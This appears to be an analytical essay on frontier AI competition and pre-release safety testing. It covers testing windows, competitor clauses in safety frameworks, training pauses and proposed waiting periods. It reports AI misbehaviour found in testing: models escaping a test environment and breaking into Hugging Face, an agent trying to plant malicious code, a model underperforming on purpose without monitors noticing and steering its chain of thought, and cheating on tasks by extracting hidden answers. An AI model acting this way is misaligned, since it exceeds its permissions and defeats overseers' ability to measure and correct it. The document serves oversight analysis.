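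Selected partners were already using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart. It scored 165 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 162. Some cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests, so a three-point gap is uncertain. But OpenAI led the general ranking throughout April and May.

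Even a public launch may not show everything a company has. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one underlying model, like their 5.2 successors, but outside evaluators could test only Fable 5. Anthropic also suspended access to both models for a time before restoring it, and a lead measured from release dates doesn't reflect such interruptions.

Epoch's August data include a few models without an ECI score, among them Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both from the summer of 2025. If either was better than OpenAI's leading model at the time, OpenAI's 216-day lead was actually two shorter leads.

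These gaps matter because companies also respond to what they believe their rivals have. A developer with a much better model in reserve may feel little pressure when it loses first place, while the leader in the public ranking may still hurry if it suspects a rival has such a model. Neither reaction would be visible in data on how long each developer held the lead.

Developers outside the leading group are far enough behind that their launches rarely threaten first place. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was six months if an open model had to outscore the closed one to count as catching up. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. Such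 a model can still take customers from the leaders, but a company deciding whether to test for another month faces a much greater threat from the two or three rivals within a few points of it.

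## How long models are tested before release

In April 2025, less than a week before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing. Swan writes in *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* that testers had about six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. One o3 tester thought OpenAI was hurrying because demand for the model had grown. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* linked the cut to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. Google had taken first place on the ECI 17 days before the Financial Times report.

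Cutting months from testing could mean that testers miss dangerous capabilities. Windows Central, citing the same report, noted that testers did not find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities until two months into their work.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder.

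The six months and the one week aren't directly comparable, because six months was the length of a whole testing programme and one week was the shortest time any tester had. METR had about three weeks with o3, which it called a relatively short time. According to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean it had less time than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. METR had spent only six days with o1-preview. The Financial Times report is good evidence that some testers had far less time than in 2023, but weaker evidence of a steady decline.

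### Testing windows on record

Developers sometimes state how long outside evaluators had with a model, usually in its system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The compilation leaves out models whose developers gave no dates, so its figures may not be typical of the industry.

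Five rows in the table are from 2026. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9. METR (2026) described the type of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol but not the duration. Callahan, in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, dates that model's public launch to July 9. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, notes that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis, but the card's section on that work doesn't say how many days it had. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that UK AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

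The last column shows the time between a rival last taking first place on the ECI and each release. US CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model | Release date | Testing window | Who tested | Latest record-setting model from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 6 months | OpenAI's testers | Before the record begins |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | About 10 weeks, inferred from dates | Outside red teams | Claude 3 Opus, 74 days earlier |
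| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 6 days | METR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 84 days earlier |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | METR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8 months earlier |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week | METR | o1, about 10 weeks earlier |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 15 days to 3 weeks; under a week for some others | METR and others | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days earlier |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 3 weeks | METR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 135 days earlier |
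| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | At most 7 days | UK AISI | GPT-5, 53 days earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 8 days; 1 week | UK AISI; US CAISI | Gemini 3 Pro, 6 days earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 3 working days; 1 week | UK AISI; US CAISI | GPT-5.2 Pro, 56 days earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 8 days | SecureBio | Gemini 3 Pro, 156 days earlier |
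| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | Not stated | METR | Claude Fable 5, 30 days earlier |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026, to selected users | None | UK AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 54 days earlier |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | "Limited", with no figure | UK AISI | Claude Fable 5.1, 2 days earlier |

Some entries in the last column are uncertain. The entry for Claude Fable 5 is uncertain because Epoch's later scores removed its lead. GPT-5.6 Sol probably set a record in July, judging by its later score. The date of Claude Fable 5.1 comes from the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

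Most of these windows are shorter than governments and evaluators have proposed. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Since o1-preview, only METR's evaluation of GPT-5 may have come close. METR received access four weeks (20 business days) before release, although its evaluation took three weeks.

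### Testing when a rival had just taken the lead

Four of the models (o3, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) came out within five weeks of a rival's record. Only o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have a stated testing window, so the table provides very little evidence about the releases that matter most.

Comparisons are fairest when the company and the evaluator stay the same. METR had six or seven days to test OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5. No rival had set a record in the 12 weeks before either release. METR had at least twice as long to test o3, even though Google had taken first place 22 days before its release. It had longer still to test GPT-5, which came out after OpenAI had been ahead for 16 weeks. UK AISI had slightly longer to test Claude Opus 4.5, released six days after Gemini 3 Pro, than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, each released more than seven weeks after a rival's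 record.

These figures show no sign that a rival's launch shortens outside testing, but there are too few to rule it out. Some of the testing also began before the rival's launch. UK AISI started testing Claude Opus 4.5 on November 13, five days before Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, so Anthropic had probably agreed the dates before it saw that launch. METR likewise gave OpenAI its first findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another model from that month, four days before Gemini 3 Pro launched. And if developers hurry for fear of rivals that never appear, as structural biologists seem to, every testing window in the table would be shorter, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect.

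The largest fall happened earlier, when testing windows shrank from about six months for GPT-4 to about ten weeks for GPT-4o and six days for o1-preview. Other companies were catching up with OpenAI during this period, and the fall fits the compression hypothesis better than anything else in the table. However, the first two figures cover broad testing programmes, while the third covers one evaluator's access to one model. OpenAI also changed how it tested and how often it released models over the same period.

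UK AISI's access to Claude models has fallen too, from about a week in late 2025 to three working days, and then to none for Mythos 5.1. Parliament heard in July 2026 that the institute was getting early access to recent core frontier models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Ticong found no public explanation for the Mythos 5.1 exception two months later. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the institute test it.

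One possible reason for the shorter testing is security. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by models in its cybersecurity tests, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. In one case, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls. Such a pause would shorten testing even without pressure from rivals.

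Evaluators' complaints suggest a wider decline in testing time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said they shared a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. These complaints add to the table because they cover evaluators who don't publish their testing dates. But Axios gave no figures for individual models, and the testers blamed the general rush to market, not lead changes.

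### Other explanations for shorter windows

A company can finish the same tests sooner if software runs them. OpenAI says its testing of GPT-5.6 included more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, in this case the equivalent of an Nvidia A100, so about 4,200 such chips could do that much work in a week. A week of testing in 2026 can therefore include searches that no team of people could have completed in six months in 2023.

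Automation helps less with unfamiliar risks, because someone has to think of the test first. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) explains that evaluators with more time can design tests for a particular model, find errors in those tests and rerun them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

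Smaller steps between models could also justify shorter tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, and AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations, recommends 20 business days for "substantially novel systems". Suppose a company replaces one release a year, tested for ten weeks, with six releases tested for one week each. Total testing falls from ten weeks to six, but the company now tests a model every two months, which leaves less time for new abilities to emerge between tests.

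The weakness of this argument is that a small step in general capability can take a model past an important threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, but it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer can't know that an update is minor until it has run at least some of the tests.

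Companies also let evaluators test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is finished. This lets testing start earlier, so the final version may need less testing. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that testing a checkpoint instead of the released model was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final models.

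Counting the days of testing before GPT-5.5's release wouldn't reveal that OpenAI changed the safeguards after the tests. SecureBio finished its work two weeks before the release and had tested the model without the filters that block biological content. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. The Decoder attributes the failed verification to a configuration problem in the version the institute received, so it isn't clear evidence of a rushed launch.

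### Why days are a poor measure of scrutiny

Outside testers may spend only a small part of their access period examining a model by hand. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, during which three of its experts questioned the model for a total of about 22 hours, or roughly one working day each. It also ran automated tests, including at least ten runs of a 322-question virology exam. It did not systematically check whether determined users could get past the safeguards.

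Evaluators also need money, because extra time would be of little use if they couldn't afford to run the tests. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that tests with small computing budgets may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of secret software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

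A day of testing is less informative when a model cheats or recognises that it is being tested. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks depended on how METR treated cheating, such as the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated task length, in hours of human work |
|---|---:|
| As failures | 11 |
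| Left out | 71 |
| As successes | More than 270 |

METR did not consider any of these a reliable measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A longer testing window would not necessarily have removed the need to rely on the company's own results.

GPT-6 Astra is even harder to test. When OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought, the working that a model produces before it answers, much more often than earlier models. UK AISI found that it did so in 93% of attempts, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More time probably would have helped in this case, because the institute didn't finish testing Astra as an agent, in which the model takes a series of actions,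 before time ran out. Those tests might have shown whether it could use such abilities to evade monitoring.

Counting calendar days can also understate how much testing a model gets. The table covers mainly outside evaluators, but a company's own staff may test a model for months before anyone else sees it. Testing can continue after release too. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6 during its preview period and planned to run automated attacks on it continuously afterwards.

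A pre-release window also doesn't cover what happens while a company develops a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, says he suspects that the published evaluations haven't represented how companies use their models internally, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

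OpenAI has responded by promising access during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had not yet named a partner or set any terms. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. If such arrangements last, the number of days of testing before release will be a weaker measure of how thoroughly a model was tested, because evaluators who have worked with it for months may need only a week for the final check.

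### Safety staff, computing power and spending

OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks, a rare published figure for the computing power used in safety work. At an assumed $2 per hour, this would cost $1.4 million. That is a small amount for a company that trains frontier models, but it covers only one kind of test on one family of models. OpenAI describes the computing cost of monitoring GPT-6 Astra for harmful behaviour as "significant" but gives no figure.

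OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't regularly publish how many people work on safety, how much they spend on it or what share of their computing power it gets. In his model of three racing companies, Gan assumed a share of 5%, which can't be checked against company accounts because there are none. Even with such figures, researchers would have to decide what counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and sales.

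Outsiders know more about changes in who runs safety work than about how much is spent on it. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that OpenAI had changed the leadership of its internal safety advisory group two months earlier without announcing it. A former employee told the publication that information about safety procedures was so divided within OpenAI that they could never tell which promises the company had kept. This is one person's account of one company, but it suggests that even staff may struggle to tell whether safety investment is rising or falling.

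Companies also rarely state how long their own staff tested the final version, when they set the launch date or which planned tests they dropped. In its Gemini 1.5 Pro report, Google said only that outside groups had access for "a number of weeks". Evaluators can't always provide these details. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report before publication. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but it cautioned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

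Independent ratings measure safety practices or model behavior rather than investment. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their practices, but it comes out much less often than the lead changes. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* scores each model on six tests of traits such as dishonesty, overconfidence and resistance to jailbreaks. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Risk Index score of any frontier model, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth despite leading on capability.

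Those two models came out within a week of each other, so both companies faced much the same competition. The difference in their scores must have come mostly from something else, such as how each company trains its models. Claude Opus 4.5 also did well, although UK AISI had only eight days to test it. A model can be relatively safe even when the outside test is short, but testers then have less time to discover whether it is unsafe.

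### A comparison that could isolate lead changes

The missing figure that would help most is the amount of testing that a company planned before it knew about a rival's launch. Researchers could then compare the plan with what happened. The effect of a lead change would be:

effect = average cut in planned testing when a rival took first place during the tests − average cut when no rival did

The comparison should stay within one company. It should measure the tests completed as well as the days spent testing, as the survey of structural biologists suggests. Rival launches that surprised the company would be the most useful, because it could have shortened its testing plans in advance for a launch it expected.

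Researchers could separate the effect of lead changes from that of competition in general by also looking at rival launches that did not set a record. If companies cut testing time just as much after those launches, the cause would be rivals' launches of any kind, not the loss of first place. Researchers could also look at cases where a company replaced its own leading model, setting a new record without losing its lead.

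This design would test the compression hypothesis but not the smaller-prize hypothesis, which is partly about how much testing companies plan. To test the second hypothesis, researchers would need to know how long each company expected to lead when it set its testing budget, and whether it planned more tests when it expected a shorter lead.

Even with full cooperation, the data would take years to collect. Suppose a rival's record cuts testing by four days on average, and other causes make the gap between planned and actual testing vary with a standard deviation of five days. Researchers would then need about 25 launches with a rival's record during testing and 25 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together have recently released about 14 main models a year, so 50 launches would take about three and a half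 years, or longer if rivals set records during fewer than half of the testing periods. Embedded assessors could start now by writing down each planned launch date and list of tests, even if they kept this information private until after the release.

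## What developers have done when rivals were close

Researchers have companies' safety policies and dated announcements, but not records of the tests that companies planned. In some of these policies and announcements, companies openly say that their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

### Clauses about competitors

Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. The baseline can be the tools people had a few years ago, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the clearest clauses.

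| Developer and date | When it may lower its protections | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's model reaches OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
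| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | None |

Rivals' models affect Meta's framework less directly. Meta treats a model as critically dangerous only if a particular threat would not occur without that model, so a similar model from a rival could keep Meta's own below the threshold.

Most of the clauses that let developers loosen their own safety restrictions are recent. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs in February and April 2025. Other companies had caught up with GPT-4 by then, so closer competition may explain the change. But models were also approaching the companies' danger thresholds, which gave the companies a separate reason to revise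 their policies.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if the people it stops can use another developer's model instead. If a rival's model already gives terrorists the same help with a biological weapon, weaker filters on a second model may add little danger.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could tell when this is true. It would have to establish that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't raise the total risk. In May 2025, Anthropic was still unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and a company usually knows much less about a rival's model.

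Even if the company is right about its rival, relaxing its own safeguards can raise the total risk. Some attackers don't know which model has the weakest safeguards, and some could do more harm with two models than with one.

The number of accidents also depends on how many people use a model. Suppose weak safeguards allow one serious accident a year per million users, and strong ones allow one per five million. A company with strong safeguards has 50 million users, and its rival with weak safeguards has 10 million, so each causes ten accidents a year. If the company relaxes its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises from 20 to 60.

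Safeguards can also erode gradually. If several companies each accept slightly more risk and then compare themselves with one another again, they can end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this erosion, but it still ties OpenAI's standard to a careless rival's. The threat of lawsuits discourages this, because a company that removes a safeguard can't easily claim later that it didn't foresee the harm.

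These clauses depend on whether a rival has passed a threshold, regardless of who is in first place, so they concern competition in general. The gap between companies still matters, because the first company past a threshold must keep its safeguards until a less careful rival catches up. If that takes six weeks instead of six months, the leader can use its clause that much sooner.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

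From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards weren't adequate for the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment to pause even if rivals didn't. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense for Anthropic to make such a commitment alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

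This is the clearest example of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals. Anthropic was only 0.3 ECI points behind OpenAI at the time. But Kaplan's argument would apply just as well if rivals stayed close and the lead never changed.

The narrower promise depends on who is leading. When the lead changes often and by small margins, a company can nearly always say in good faith that it isn't clearly ahead. Frequent lead changes could therefore mean that the promise binds no company, even though it would bind a dominant one.

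The Center for AI Safety organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. Some of Anthropic's staff had already criticised the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left the company in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but believed the company was trying its best.

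In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends the company's wider strategy by arguing that a leading company can influence others to adopt better safety practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this influence doesn't justify speeding up the field if even the best practices are inadequate. If Amodei is right that leading brings influence over rivals' safety work, however, a company could hurry to take the lead for the sake of safety.

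### Restricted releases and training pauses

Anthropic had dropped its commitment but still delayed some of its work later in 2026, and OpenAI also delayed some of its own. The table shows which developer was ahead each time, based on Epoch's ranking of public models.

| Decision | Company in first place | What the company delayed | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | OpenAI | Public access to a Mythos model | About two months, until Claude Fable 5 |
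| OpenAI, July and August | Probably OpenAI | Part of the training of its newest models, and its largest training run | Two weeks for the first, no stated end for the second |
| Anthropic, around August | Probably OpenAI | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Anthropic and OpenAI, level | The start of its next model's training | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Anthropic and OpenAI, level | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |

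In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI led the general ranking throughout.

Anthropic may therefore have accepted second place while it had a better model in reserve, as the smaller-prize hypothesis predicts. It had already reached its revenue target for the year, so it could wait. It may also have lacked the spare computing power to offer such a model to everyone.

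OpenAI slowed down in stages. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It later let some of this work resume under tighter controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

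Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and error. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in and Astra's abilities as the reasons. Neither reason concerns a rival's position, and some of the paused work had to wait for secure systems.

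The new monitoring will probably cost OpenAI more than the pause did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI won't bill customers for it. Over a year, the added computing equals ten extra weeks of the same work.

OpenAI lost very little time in first place by slowing GPT-6 Astra's development. It launched the model 27 days after saying it was slowing development and two days after Claude Fable 5.1 took the lead. OpenAI might have launched Astra sooner without the extra safeguards, but it announced no earlier launch date to compare with.

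At the time, OpenAI appeared to be slowing down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts its pause with Anthropic's statement on August 14 that its most capable models didn't need one if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) links that pause to two incidents in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5.

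The two pauses are weak evidence of whether either company would slow down for a rival's sake, because both had security failures to fix. By disclosing late, Anthropic also missed a chance to reassure OpenAI. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of pacing, a firm that stops can get its rival to stop too only if the rival notices.

OpenAI may have slowed down again in the autumn. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader wrote that safety problems had delayed OpenAI for about as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. The reader gave no dates or source, so this is weak evidence.

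### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company will slow down when a rival is level with it, because no incident forced the decision. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei wrote that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

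Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The frequency of lead changes supports his view. First place passed from one company to another eight times in the 28 months to June 2026, a rate that implies about a one-in-three chance of a change in any six-week period.

The delay may still do little to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so pretraining can use better methods when it starts. A company that delays can therefore lose more time against its rivals than the world gains to prepare.

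Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining models and been about to use its computing power for later stages anyway. If so, the delay would have set the company back much less than six weeks.

The pause on general releases could hurt Anthropic more than the training delay, because it affects models that are nearer to launch and has no fixed end date. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wants its safety measures to keep up with development. If OpenAI releases a better model during the pause, Anthropic will have to accept second place or lift the pause, and its choice will be better evidence of its restraint than the announcement was.

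Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, writes that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Moving staff is a more direct investment in safety than a delay, which creates time without ensuring that anyone uses it well.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news. But they may have been reacting to the rest of Amodei's essay, which proposed new laws for the industry, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost the company nothing.

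### Why the cases don't give an average

These decisions show that developers in close competition can delay training, restrict a release or pay for more monitoring. Kaplan cited competitors as a reason to drop a commitment, and OpenAI cited its own security problems as a reason to slow down. But nobody can calculate from these decisions how much a typical lead change raises or lowers safety investment.

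Companies have good reason to announce restraint and to keep quiet about a test they skipped. Even restraint can stay secret for weeks, as Anthropic's summer pause did. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says it hasn't at other times and that some of its good decisions may have been forced. A fair count would have to include all of these decisions, even those that never became public.

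The cases also lack a comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic were within a few points of each other each time, so we can't see what either would have done with a distant rival. The summer's incidents also affected both companies at about the same time, shortly before the lead changed hands twice.

### How a common waiting period would work

A company that delays alone risks falling behind, so several developers have asked for rules that would apply to everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's November essay.

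Amodei's most specific proposal is a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company couldn't use the model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the period. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models.

A common minimum testing period weakens the link between rivalry and testing because a company no longer gains anything by finishing its tests early. For example, one developer might finish a model ten days before its rival finishes a similar one. If the first developer tests its model for 30 days before using it in research and the rival tests for only five, then without a minimum the rival starts using its model 15 days sooner.

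With a 60-day wait for both, the careful developer starts on day 60 and the rival on day 70. The careful developer keeps its ten-day lead, and neither would gain by testing for less than 60 days. If a thorough test took 90 days, however, the last 30 would still delay the careful developer relative to its rival.

The rule would give companies time for testing but would not ensure that they used it. Staff could spend the 60 days preparing a product launch instead. Companies might also rush training to start the waiting period sooner.

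Amodei's version of the proposal covers research use, not sales. A company could still release a model to the public after a week of testing, so lawmakers would need a similar minimum wait for releases to protect that testing time directly. His version would help most in a race for a final prize, where the pressure is on testing before internal use.

Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Anthropic's main releases have recently come 62 days apart on average. If a company finished a better model every 62 days, a 14-day wait would leave its capability researchers with a model between 14 and 76 days old. With a 90-day wait, their model would be between 90 and 152 days old, so they would always be at least one generation behind.

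Lifland estimates how much each wait would delay two milestones if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. His estimates are medians, and he considers those for the longer wait highly uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

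In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Even if dangerous AI were six generations away, he argues, one such wait per generation would add only 12 weeks. Lifland is more positive, partly because the experiment gives Anthropic practice in using a waiting period.

### Objections to a waiting period

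Someone would have to check that companies were complying. A regulator can see when a model goes on sale, but not whether the company's researchers are using it to write training code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would also have to judge when training had finished and which models were significantly more capable. Otherwise, a company could release a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule covers every such improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

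Rivals that the rule doesn't bind are a harder problem. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. By Lifland's estimates, a 60 to 90 day wait would use up between a sixth and a third of such a lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and could use up 29% to 83% of it by the second milestone.

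Amodei would combine the waiting period with stricter export controls on China, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. They disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs. A domestic rule could provide a few extra months, but no American lead is long enough to provide many years.

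A common wait could also protect the companies already in front. In the example with two developers, the one that finished first kept its lead however fast its rival could have tested. Amodei acknowledges that his company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. But his proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Smaller companies could still use their newest models immediately, so the wait would help them catch up with the leaders while making it harder for the leaders to overtake one another. Exempting more companies would reduce the protection for incumbents but leave more rivals free to race.

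Companies may not be able to avoid these difficulties by private agreement. Amodei notes that some useful coordination between competitors faces legal obstacles and would need government support.

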